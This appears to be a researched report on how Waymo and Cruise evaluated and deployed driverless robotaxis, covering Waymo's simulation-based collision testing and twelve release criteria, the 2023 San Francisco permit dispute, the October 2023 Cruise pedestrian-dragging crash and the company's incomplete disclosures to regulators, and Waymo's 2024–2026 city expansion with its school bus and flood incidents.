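1. **List the possible conflicts.** Engineers combine types of road user, positions, maneuvers, road features and traffic signals. They drop combinations that cannot cause a conflict or cannot occur in the operating domain. They also note conditions that could make a conflict harder to handle, such as a steep hill, a low sun or a blocked view.
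2. **Compare the list with real events.** National crash databases reveal types of crash that the engineers may have missed. Because police reports say little about the seconds before impact, Waymo also uses video and sensor data from ordinary drivers' crashes and near-crashes, and recordings from its own cars. These sources supply realistic speeds and accelerations as well.
3. **Fill in the details.** Engineers decide which details matter. If a car pulls out of a driveway, for instance, parked vehicles that hide it matter more than whether the road has three lanes or five. They then give each speed, distance and position a value. Most scenarios use sensor data from staged encounters on a closed course. The engineers can alter another vehicle's speed or position afterward, so that an encounter that was safe to stage becomes an emergency in simulation. They create scenarios entirely by computer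 if staging them would be too dangerous or impractical, as with light rail.
4. **Check the difficulty.** A scenario says little if an attentive driver would always avoid the crash or never could. Waymo varies the reaction time of a simulated human driver and checks whether the collision rate changes significantly within each group of scenarios. If it doesn't, engineers add more scenarios to that group.

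For San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, Waymo started with its Chandler scenarios and looked for gaps. Its cars, with safety drivers on board, encountered eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the two new areas as in Chandler. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in Chandler. Across both new areas, people on scooters and skateboards passed close by at speed 17 times as often. Engineers therefore added scenarios in which pedestrians break out of a crowd, scooter riders suddenly leave a crosswalk, and a person jumps from the back of a double-parked truck.

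Waymo then checked the list against road tests. It reviewed 419 simulated collisions from cases in which a safety driver had taken over and another road user had started the conflict. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of them, or 25%, so Waymo added new scenarios. Nearly half of the gaps involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. The list already covered most of the conflicts, but a quarter is a substantial share to miss, so the method still depended on supervised driving to find them.

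### The attentive human driver

Waymo compares its car with a simulated driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), who is sober and already looking at the danger. No real driver meets this standard all the time, since everyone occasionally looks away from the road.

The model's reaction time, fitted to recordings of people who were watching the road, depends on how quickly the surprise unfolds, which Waymo calls the ramp-up time:

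reaction time = a + b × ramp-up time

A driver reacts sooner to a car that swerves abruptly than to one that drifts across a lane. Waymo can make the benchmark stricter by lowering *a*, which makes the simulated driver react faster in every situation. It uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles, because pedestrians and cyclists are more likely to be severely injured. Kusano and colleagues do not give either value.

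Once the modeled driver reacts, Waymo simulates braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the response with the best outcome. This gives the model an advantage over a real driver, who has to choose without knowing the result. In an earlier Waymo study of reconstructed fatal crashes, replacing the driver who had to respond with the model eliminated 84% of the serious-injury risk. The model is a demanding standard for emergencies, but it depends on Waymo's assumptions about how people brake and steer.

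### How software passes

Waymo runs the candidate software and the simulated human through the same scenarios and counts two outcomes.

The first is collisions, meaning any contact with another road user. Waymo leaves out contacts that affect only the rear of its car or happen while the car is stationary.

The second is serious-injury events. For each collision, Waymo estimates the probability that someone suffers at least a serious injury, which is level 3 on crash researchers' six-level scale. A collision between vehicles counts if the probability is 5% or more. The threshold is 10% for adult pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and 1.5% for child pedestrians, because a child is more likely to be hit by the lower part of the car.

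Waymo groups the scenarios by type of conflict and type of road user. To pass, the software must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the simulated human in each group, across all vehicle conflicts combined, and across all pedestrian and cyclist conflicts combined. It may do worse than the simulated human in individual scenarios.

Waymo continues to review a software version after it passes. One version had more collisions than its predecessor in a group of scenarios with pedestrians crossing in front of the car. Engineers found that the older software had braked lightly and passed close by, while the new version braked earlier and harder. This change also affected when the simulated human began to react, and the net difference between the two versions was one collision. Waymo judged the new behavior more cautious and made no further changes. That seems reasonable,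 but it means the result depended partly on the engineers' interpretation as well as the collision count.

### The results, and where they apply

The evaluation for San Francisco and downtown Phoenix used more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups. Of these scenarios, 48% involved pedestrians or cyclists and the rest involved vehicles. The software met both conditions in every group.

All of these scenarios ran in simulation, so the result depends on the simulator's accuracy. To check it, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a closed course each time it begins driverless operation in a new domain, using soft dummies that the car can safely hit. The simulator has to produce at least as many collisions as the real car. This check is useful for pedestrians and cyclists, but Waymo cannot test conflicts between full-size vehicles this way. Waymo also ran the whole evaluation about ten times with the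 same software, and the scores barely changed.

Kusano and colleagues reported that the software passed, but not how many collisions it or the simulated human had, so readers cannot tell whether the software far outperformed the simulated human or only matched it in most groups. The scenarios are also not weighted by how often they occur, so the result cannot be converted into an expected crash rate.

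These results are for roads with speed limits up to 30 mph. By August 2023, the DMV had approved Waymo to operate on roads with limits up to 65 mph, at any hour and in rain or fog, and the commission then allowed paid rides under the same conditions. Waymo may have tested faster roads separately, but the published results do not cover them.

### What the 2023 safety case paper adds

In March 2023, Favaro and colleagues at Waymo published *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, which sets out how collision avoidance testing and the other parts of a safety case should fit together.

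The paper starts from the three layers in Waymo's 2020 account: the hardware, the driving behavior and the running of the service. It treats safety as something the company has to establish again as the software and operating domain change. Its main addition is a way to judge the safety argument, which is that a company should explain why its criteria are sufficient together and why the methods behind each result can be trusted. For example, a pass in collision avoidance testing would need evidence that the simulator is accurate and that other tests cover what this one leaves out.

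This is a stronger standard than a list of tests because it requires a company to look for gaps between the tests. But the paper is a general guide that any developer could use. It does not include the completed safety case for San Francisco, with its thresholds and results, so outsiders could learn how Waymo thought a safety case should work but could not check the one it had made.

### What the city reported

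In January 2023 San Francisco's transport agencies and its Mayor's Office on Disability objected to Waymo's application for paid driverless service. They wanted the commission to keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to let the fleet grow only in set steps, but they did not oppose all commercial service. Most of the incidents they knew of at that point involved Cruise.

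By May the agencies had more reports about Waymo. SFMTA's *San Francisco Comments on the Draft Resolution* (2023), filed jointly by the city's Municipal Transportation Agency and two other city agencies, counted 5 incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars in January, 10 in February, 34 in March and 30 in April. The reports came from the public, city employees, the news media and social media, and the city believed that most incidents went unreported. Waymo was also expanding its driverless service, and the city did not have the mileage to calculate a rate, so the increase does not show that the cars were getting worse.

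The most serious complaints came from the fire department. Its staff had written 18 reports of driverless cars from both companies interfering with emergency work, and its leaders said there had been other cases. In one incident, on April 25, a Waymo car blocked a fire truck's path in the Glen Park neighborhood. The city also described a January 13 incident in which a Waymo car drove into a construction site and stopped just short of an open trench where city employees were working.

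The city also argued that Waymo's cars might injure people more often than human drivers do. It found two injury crashes in 1.9 million miles between June and November 2022, or 104 per 100 million miles, compared with a national figure of 80. The commission rejected the comparison because the mileage was small and national roads differ greatly from San Francisco's. The mileage was indeed too small, since two crashes in that distance are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 13 to 376 per 100 million miles, if such crashes occur independently. Both crashes happened with a safety driver on board. In one, another car hit a Waymo that was waiting at a red arrow. In the other, Waymo said its car made no contact with anything.

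The commission's own evidence had a similar weakness. The commission called Waymo's record good and noted that the company's driverless cars in California had not been in any crash that caused an injury, but it did not say how far they had driven. On the day of the vote, Commissioner John Reynolds said there was not yet enough data to compare automated cars with human drivers.

### Waymo's reply and the commission's answer

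Waymo replied to the January objections on January 30, before the city filed the fire department's reports. It argued that its application met every requirement and that this procedure was the wrong place to raise new issues such as unplanned stops. Waymo also said that the DMV had already approved the operating domain and that cities could use their existing enforcement powers to deal with traffic disruption.

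That last point was weaker than it sounded because, according to SFMTA, police could not ticket a driverless car for a moving violation under California law. In its reply, Waymo mainly addressed what the commission was entitled to consider, and presented no evidence that its cars could avoid blocking a road or move quickly after blocking one.

The commission agreed that unplanned stops and poor interactions with firefighters were hazards, but it called the city's examples anecdotes and found them insufficient to change its decision. It set no limits on hours, area or fleet size. It said it would develop better reporting requirements in a separate proceeding, although the city had asked it to do this first. The commission could have delayed or limited the permit, but it chose to apply the requirements it had adopted in 2020, before San Francisco had any experience with driverless service.

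### A stopped car can pass the test

Waymo's published tests did not address the fire department's main complaint. Collision avoidance testing counts contacts and injuries, so a car that stops in front of a fire truck and stays there passes if it hits nothing, even if someone dies because of the delay. Kusano and colleagues also excluded failures of the car's equipment and anything that might happen to other traffic after the car had stopped.

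Supervised driving can also hide this problem, which becomes visible only when nobody in the car can drive it away. If a car hesitates in front of an ambulance, the safety driver can take over and move it within seconds. The counterfactual simulations described in Waymo's Phoenix study follow the car for only a few seconds after such a takeover and check for collisions, so they would not show that the car might have blocked the street for ten minutes without the takeover.

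Waymo had other methods that could have covered blocked roads. Its 2020 account of its safety methods included hazard analysis and measures of whether the car completes its trips and follows the rules of the road. Its passenger safety plan contained procedures for staff to follow after a car made an unplanned stop, and the commission considered these adequate. But Waymo did not publish how often its cars stopped in the wrong place, how long they stayed or how often they delayed an emergency vehicle, and the commission did not require those figures before it voted.

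The DMV's 2026 rules cover much of what the city had asked for. Companies must answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds and report immobilized cars. If officials close off an emergency scene, a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. Police can send a company a notice when one of its cars commits a moving violation. The DMV can also restrict a fleet's size, location or speed, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

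## Cruise in San Francisco, and the return of its safety drivers

The same two state agencies regulated Cruise and Waymo, and Cruise began charging for driverless rides more than a year before Waymo did. In October 2023, less than three months after the commission's vote on both companies, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without safety drivers.

Cruise began carrying passengers without safety drivers in San Francisco in the fall of 2021. A report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the commission, dates the start of the service to September, but Cruise's *One Million Driverless Miles* (2023) dates the first ride to November. Paid rides began in June 2022. Cruise's main statistical evidence came after both steps because it relied on miles the cars had already driven on their own.

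### Cruise's comparison with ride-hail drivers

By February 2023 Cruise had driven a million driverless miles, nearly all of them in San Francisco. Cruise reported 36 collisions over that distance, including one that caused an injury. In that collision, the Cruise car was turning left, and the other driver was going straight through a turn-only lane at more than 40 mph.

Cruise compared this record with 5.6 million miles driven in the city by human ride-hail drivers between 2016 and 2018. Institutes at the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech had collected the data with Cruise and General Motors (GM). In September 2023, days before the crash that ended its service, Cruise published a more precise human benchmark in *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*. PR Newswire's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* gave the new percentages.

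| Type of collision | Human ride-hail drivers, per million miles (revised) | Cruise, first comparison | Cruise, revised comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| All collisions | 64.9 | 54% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Driver or car was the main contributor | 32.5 | 92% fewer | 94% fewer |
| Meaningful risk of injury | 11.8 | 73% fewer | 74% fewer |

These percentages depend on which collisions Cruise counted. A rate 65% below 64.9 is about 23 collisions in a million miles, not 36. Cruise left out contacts too light for a human driver to report, to try to make the two datasets comparable. That is reasonable, but with all 36 collisions the reduction would have been about 45%.

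The human rate also involved judgment. The larger of the two research fleets recorded about 36 crashes per million miles and the smaller about 50, but the combined estimate was higher than either. Cruise combined the two rates with its own statistical model, which was meant to correct for crashes that one fleet's instruments had missed. For the second row of the table, Cruise assumed that human drivers were mainly responsible for half of their crashes, but judged its own cars' responsibility case by case.

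### What Chen and Shladover found

In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) made a separate comparison at the University of California, Berkeley, with funding from the DMV. They used Uber's 2020 crash and mileage reports to the commission as the human benchmark. For supervised test cars, they used reports to the DMV from Waymo, Cruise, Lyft and Zoox, covering about three years to late 2022. For driverless cars, they combined the commission's data with crash reports to NHTSA, from March 2022 to August 2023. All the driving was in San Francisco.

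| Group | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | Share of crashes with injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 | 24.0% |
| Supervised test cars | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 | 15.9% |
| Waymo, driverless | 995,000 | 14 | 14.1 | 0% |
| Cruise, driverless, unpaid rides | 461,000 | 27 | 58.6 | 0% |
| Cruise, driverless, paid rides | 266,000 | 17 | 63.9 | 11.8% |

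Cruise's crash rate was about four times that of Uber drivers, although Cruise had reported that its cars had far fewer collisions than human drivers. The two comparisons conflict largely because they use different human benchmarks. Cruise's estimate for ride-hail drivers was also about four times the Uber figure. The Uber figure is probably too low, because Uber drivers may not tell the company about every minor crash, while operators of automated cars must report every crash to NHTSA, however minor. But Chen and Shladover thought Cruise's benchmark might be too high, because it may have counted some crashes twice and used a citywide rate that was higher than the rate for the area where the researchers were most confident.

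The injury column shows the share of crashes that hurt someone, not the number of injuries per mile. Cruise's 11.8% is two crashes out of 17. Across both of its services, that is 2.8 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.7 for Uber. Two crashes are too few to show a difference. If such crashes occur independently, two are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 10 per million miles.

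Comparing Waymo with Cruise is more useful, because both companies drove in the same city and reported to NHTSA under the same rule, but the size of the gap between their crash rates is uncertain. Chen and Shladover counted 727,000 driverless miles for Cruise through August 2023, but the company had announced a million by February and expected two million by the middle of the year. Some of its driving may have been outside the two passenger programs they counted. If the 44 crashes happened over two million miles, Cruise's rate would have been about 22 per million, and chance could explain the difference from Waymo's.

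The driving conditions also differed. Uber drivers worked at all hours, while the driverless cars drove more at night, when traffic is lighter, and stayed off the fastest main roads. Chen and Shladover concluded that the data could not yet show whether automated cars were more or less safe than human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a later study did not answer the question for Cruise because only Waymo's mileage was available.

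### The crash of October 2, 2023

A week after the August vote, a Cruise car failed to yield to a fire truck with its lights and siren on. The collision injured a passenger, and the DMV limited the number of cars Cruise could run.

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light on Market Street. A woman was crossing the far side of the intersection against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the Cruise car's path, and the Nissan's driver fled.

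The Cruise car began to brake a quarter of a second before impact and hit the woman at 18.6 mph. Its front wheel ran over her. The car stopped, but about 0.05 seconds later it started moving again to pull over, with her trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated the crash for Cruise, traced the second movement to a mistake about where the car had hit her. Just before impact, the laser sensors used for tracking detected only her raised leg, so the software recorded a side collision and the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabeled the edge of the lane. It stopped because a wheel was slipping against her body, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise it might have driven as far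 as 100 feet. A side camera had her legs in view throughout.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) was more critical of the car's driving. While she was crossing its lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Koopman also pointed out that the car could have stopped in time if it had braked the instant she entered its lane, though no real system reacts without delay.

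There is less disagreement about the dragging. Exponent found that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, argued that a safety driver could have prevented it, and so could a rule requiring the car to wait for remote staff before moving. A safety driver would probably have had time to intervene, because the second movement lasted about seven seconds and Exponent put most drivers' reaction to an obvious hazard at 1.5 seconds or less. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over.

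Koopman suggested that Cruise may have programmed the car to pull over so quickly because of complaints about robotaxis blocking traffic. If so, trying to fix one problem with driverless cars made another worse. A safety driver can decide whether a stopped car should move, but without one the software has to detect what is underneath the car.

### Why the crash rate did not reveal the fault

By Cruise's count, this was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles. Human drivers in San Francisco would have had about two serious-injury crashes over that distance, according to Waymo's benchmark, so one such crash would not have made Cruise's average look worse than theirs.

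On October 3, Cruise's safety and engineering teams raised the question of grounding the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer kept it operating because they decided that the company's overall safety record did not justify grounding it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

The fault appeared only after a particular kind of collision, so millions of ordinary miles provided little evidence about it. Tests that stop at the first impact, as Waymo's Phoenix simulations did, would also have missed it. Engineers would have been more likely to find it by placing a dummy under the car and checking whether the car stayed still, or by analyzing the risks of moving after any collision with a person. Some Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical", but Koopman considered it foreseeable that a crash could throw a pedestrian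 into another lane.

A high rate of minor crashes, or other incidents, might still have been a reason to look more closely. On October 16, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. It cited four cases, two of which it had found only on social media.

### What Cruise told regulators

By the morning of October 3, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. According to notes from a meeting to prepare for NHTSA, a company lawyer considered it the "biggest issue candidly". The team still planned to play a 45-second video of the crash and wait for questions.

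During the NHTSA meeting, the video kept freezing, and the employee playing it paused at the first impact and never resumed. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, either then or to the DMV an hour later. The DMV said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played or tried to play the whole video, but a forensic check of the employee's computer was inconclusive. That afternoon the video played properly for San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, who asked about the car's second movement.

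Cruise also kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, even though senior staff knew it had moved again.

NHTSA received the full video on October 3, but Cruise's first two crash reports to the agency left out the dragging, although the instructions asked for details of what happened after the crash. Cruise had largely left these reports to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging when he filed the first one. Cruise added the car's second movement to its third report in early November, after GM urged it to. The DMV received the full video on October 13, and the commission received it on October 19, with a written account that mentioned the car pulling over but not that it had dragged anyone.

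California's rules increased this dependence on the company. Chen and Shladover noted that once a company moved from testing to deployment, it no longer had to report its mileage or disengagements to the DMV. Cruise also concluded that the DMV's detailed collision form applied only to cars with a testing permit, and did not file one for this crash. The state therefore received less routine information about Cruise's cars just as they began driving without a human witness on board.

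### Suspension, and the end of the service

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023) lists among the grounds that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. It paused driverless service in all its markets that week and recalled the software in 950 cars.

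Quinn Emanuel's report, published in January 2024, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found no proof that employees had meant to mislead them. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, but it did not interview the regulators. Its clients were Cruise and GM, and *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) observed that the report left out GM's internal discussions. The report also did not assess whether the cars were safe.

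The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating too, Smart Cities Dive reported. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over its incomplete crash reports. That November, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, it accepted a $500,000 fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, which was more serious than what the law firm had found.

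Vogt had left in November 2023, and Cruise cut about a quarter of its workforce. After months off public roads, it resumed automated driving in Phoenix in May 2024, with safety drivers back behind the wheel. Cruise had not restored driverless service anywhere by December 10, 2024, when GM announced that it would stop funding robotaxi development. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, and moved Cruise's technical work into driver assistance for personal cars.

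## Waymo's expansion from city to city, 2024 to 2026

Waymo took years to remove its safety drivers in Phoenix and San Francisco. It now follows a standard sequence in each new metropolitan area. Staff first drive the cars manually, then let the system drive with a safety driver, or "autonomous specialist", at the wheel. Waymo then offers rider-only trips to employees, next to people it invites from a list, and finally to anyone with the app.

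Waymo removed the safety drivers in Miami in November 2025, and by then it was calling this step "routine". Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) said that Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando would follow within weeks.

### City by city

The table covers the three stages without a safety driver.

| Metro area | Employees only | First public riders | Open to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | – | – | By November 2025 |
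| Austin | – | – | 2025 |
| Atlanta | – | – | 2025 |
| Miami | November 18, 2025 | By July 2026 | – |
| Orlando | Planned for late 2025 | February 2026 | – |
| Dallas | Planned for late 2025 | February 2026 | August 4, 2026 |
| Houston | Planned for late 2025 | February 2026 | August 20, 2026 |
| San Antonio | Planned for late 2025 | February 2026 | October 14, 2026 |
| Nashville | – | April 2026 | June 25, 2026 |
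| Denver | Announced July 8, 2026 | September 1, 2026 | – |
| San Diego | Announced July 8, 2026 | September 1, 2026 | October 14, 2026 |
| Tampa | Announced July 8, 2026 | September 1, 2026 | October 14, 2026 |
| Las Vegas | Announced July 8, 2026 | September 14, 2026 | – |

The stages between removing the safety driver and opening to everyone have become shorter. In San Francisco, employees were the only passengers in driverless cars for about eight months. In Denver, San Diego and Tampa, that stage lasted less than eight weeks. The next stage, when only invited members of the public could ride, took six weeks in San Diego and Tampa, less than three months in Nashville, about six months in Dallas and Houston, and about eight months in San Antonio. Invitation-only service can still be large. Waymo carried nearly 150,000 people in Dallas before opening to everyone.

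It is less clear that the supervised stage became shorter. Fast Company's *Waymo is bringing fully autonomous driving to five more cities* quotes a company representative as saying that Los Angeles went faster than the cities before it, Austin faster than Los Angeles, and Atlanta faster still. But Denver, Las Vegas and San Diego still needed a person on board in November 2025, and Waymo did not announce driverless trips there until nearly eight months later. In San Francisco, Waymo began rides without a safety driver only about seven months after its first public rides with one. It had already tested there before those public rides began, so the periods are not strictly comparable.

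Regulatory approval also affected the timing in California. The DMV approved Waymo's larger operating domain on November 21, 2025, according to Waymo's filing with the commission. *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026) reports that the company received its final approval for San Diego only in August 2026. Waymo took its first public riders there less than two weeks later.

### Why the counts differ

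Waymo said it was carrying public riders in 14 cities on September 1, 2026. This matches the 11 areas that Quartz (2026) listed in July plus Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Las Vegas later became the 15th. Herger (2026) counted one more each time, with 15 on September 1 in *Waymo is now live in Tampa, San Diego, and Denver* and 16 two weeks later in *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*. The extra one may be a part of the San Francisco Bay Area that Waymo does not count separately.

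These totals include places where only invited riders could use the service. In Denver, for example, Waymo started with selected riders and added others over time (Prentzel, 2026, *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*). If Denver and Las Vegas were still admitting people gradually in mid-October, about 13 areas were open to everyone.

Waymo itself has blurred the distinction between areas it serves and areas open to everyone. In July it said anyone could download the app and hail a car in more than ten cities. It served 11 areas at the time, but Dallas, Houston and San Antonio were not yet open to everyone, so at most eight fit that description.

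### Twelve criteria for a release

Waymo says it reviews a new city the same way it reviews a major software update or a new type of vehicle. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, sets out the twelve criteria for that review. Waymo's 2020 paper had described the methods behind the criteria but did not give a complete list of what a release has to satisfy.

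| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards in the hardware, driving behavior and operations, by likelihood and worst plausible harm |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and how serious the result would be |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each written requirement, and the risk from any it has not passed |
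| Collision avoidance testing | Collisions and likely injuries in emergencies that other people start, compared with a model driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slowing and strandings, including delays to other vehicles |
| Rules of the road | Scores in set scenarios, and rates of violations or of success per encounter for the most important rules |
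| Vulnerable road users | Overall performance around pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | How well the tests cover situations likely to cause serious injury, how often staff discover new ones, and how the car performs in them |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, by the worst harm each could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve risks above "very low" on time |
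| Field safety | How well staff monitor the cars in service and respond to new risks, including by suspending service |

The impeded progress criterion addresses San Francisco's main complaint from 2023, because a car that blocks a street without hitting anything can now count against a release. Waymo sets target rates for stops near fast roads, delays to other vehicles, and cars that staff have to retrieve.

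Some criteria measure driving, and others measure whether staff have completed work such as a hazard analysis. A release does not need to pass each one separately. Favarò and colleagues write that no criterion outranks the others and that one failing indicator is seldom decisive, although single events have blocked releases and restricted cars already in service.

Approval has three levels. Each method has an owner, who writes a report on the release and recommends targets. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and recommends a decision. The Waymo Safety Board then approves the targets and the release. A separate team checks this process when it writes the safety case, but everyone involved works for Waymo.

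The board can also approve a release with restrictions. It can exclude conditions such as denser fog, introduce the software in stages, or cap the miles the fleet may drive and divide them among cities. Mileage limits let Waymo expose fewer people where it is less certain of the risk. Favarò and colleagues give the example of software approved for rain in two cities, one of which may get heavier downpours, making the risk there less certain.

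The paper omits the passing scores for scenario tests, the target rates for collisions, violations and stops, and the mileage limits for each city, all of which remain private. One requirement appears as "X%". Favarò and colleagues argue that the industry and regulators should agree on what to measure before they agree on minimum values, but Waymo already has internal targets.

### What the outside auditor checked

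TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, has audited parts of Waymo's safety work. In December 2024 Waymo (2024) reported TÜV SÜD's review of its program for training and working with emergency responders. In November 2025 Waymo (2025) announced two more audits, one of its safety case program and one of its remote assistance.

For the safety case audit, TÜV SÜD reviewed Waymo's policies for making claims, finding evidence and managing the process, and interviewed staff to check that they followed these policies. It found that the program met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases, and followed guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. The remote assistance audit included a multi-day site visit and compared training and procedures with another consortium guide.

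These audits are independent evidence that Waymo has a documented process and uses it. They do not show that the thresholds are strict enough or that a particular release is ready for a particular city. Waymo's summary does not mention the auditor rerunning simulations or testing the car. Waymo could follow its process well and still approve software with a fault that nobody thought to test for.

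### From old cities to new ones

When Waymo removes the safety driver in a new city, it has no driverless miles there, so the most direct evidence of how its cars perform without a driver comes from other cities.

Waymo says it compares the system's driving in each new city with a "proven baseline", looks for local peculiarities and adjusts the software if necessary. It tests the changes on the road and in simulation before releasing them. Waymo also says each new city has required fewer adjustments, which is plausible because traffic law and driver behavior are largely similar across American cities. But it does not say how many supervised miles it drives in a city, which peculiarities it found, or how large a difference from the baseline would delay a launch.

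Insurers face a similar problem when they price coverage in a city with no claims history. Jang (2026) adapted a standard insurance method to this problem in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. Jang used 648 crashes that Waymo reported to NHTSA between June 2025 and April 2026 in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Over an estimated 116 million driverless miles, that is an average of 5.59 crashes per million miles. This is about ten times the rate of liability claims because it includes minor crashes and crashes Waymo did not cause.

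Insurers do not rely entirely on a city's own record when it is short. They combine it with the average:

estimate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average rate

Z, the "credibility" of the city's record, ranges from 0 to 1 and rises as the city accumulates miles. Austin had 10.15 crashes per million miles but only about 7 million miles, so its Z was 0.115. Its estimate was therefore 0.115 × 10.15 + 0.885 × 5.59, or about 6.1. Even Phoenix, with 47 million miles, had a Z of only 0.455, so more than half of its estimate came from the average.

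Waymo has no crash record in a new city, so Jang predicts the crash rate there from the cities most like it. A small neural network measures how similar cities are, using features such as road layout, intersections, population density and human crash records. On a scale where 1 means identical, Denver scores 0.76 with Austin and 0.74 with Phoenix. The model predicts a median of 0.98 crashes per million miles for Denver, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 3.94. Miami's interval is much wider, from 0.05 to 11.3.

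The medians look too low, because even Phoenix, which had the lowest rate of the four existing cities, had 2.9 crashes per million miles. They are probably low because Jang's formula for a new city leaves out the effect of the software version. In the fitted model, the version involved in about 99% of the crashes has a rate roughly six times the baseline. Including this effect would raise Denver's median to about 6, close to the four-city average. The width of the intervals is therefore more informative than the medians.

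Jang also tested the method by hiding each of the four cities in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. Models that assumed the same crash rate in every city predicted badly, especially for Phoenix. Models that allowed the rate to differ between cities did much better, but those using the similarity scores did no better than a simpler model that treated all the cities as equally alike. Jang estimated from simulations that it would take about twelve cities to reliably detect any advantage from the scores. Waymo now operates in more than twelve, but a new test would also need mileage for each of them.

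The differences between cities are uncertain because Jang divided the recent mileage according to each city's share of all Waymo's driverless miles through 2025. Austin joined only in 2025, so this method probably understates its recent mileage and overstates its crash rate. The opposite is probably true of Phoenix, where Waymo has driven longest. Still, the test gives some support to Waymo's practice of setting mileage limits city by city instead of assuming one average applies everywhere.

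Methods like this can transfer estimates only for the risks they measure. Jang warns that road features and human crash data may miss problems specific to automated cars, such as how they handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Several of Waymo's failures since 2025 have involved problems specific to automated cars.

### Stopped school buses

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. Austin's school district then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its stopped buses.

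Waymo assured the district in a November 5 letter that it had changed its software, but five of the 19 violations came after that letter, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo installed the new software between November 5 and 17, so some of those cars may not have had it yet. But the district identified at least three violations after the installation was complete, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

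The district asked Waymo to stop operating when children were getting on and off buses. In a November 24 email, NHTSA asked the company whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to suspend service because it believed the software changes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On December 10, the company filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, which covered the software it had already installed in November.

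The fix was incomplete. A Waymo car passed another Austin school bus on January 12, 2026, bringing the district's total to 24 (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). On January 23, the NTSB began investigating that case and similar ones. By then, Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025 (Education Week, 2026).

Passing a stopped school bus rarely causes a crash, so Waymo's cars could have this fault and still have a good crash record. The criterion on rules of the road is better suited to finding the fault, because it can measure how often the cars respond correctly to a stopped bus. That rate cannot be calculated from the districts' counts, which leave out the buses for which Waymo's cars stopped correctly.

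### Flooded roads

When Waymo opened to the public in San Antonio and three other cities in February, it said its technology could handle conditions including sudden downpours (Waymo, 2026). On April 20 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected the water and slowed but kept going, and the flood swept it into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt. Another flood incident had occurred in the city about two weeks earlier, according to Electrek (2026).

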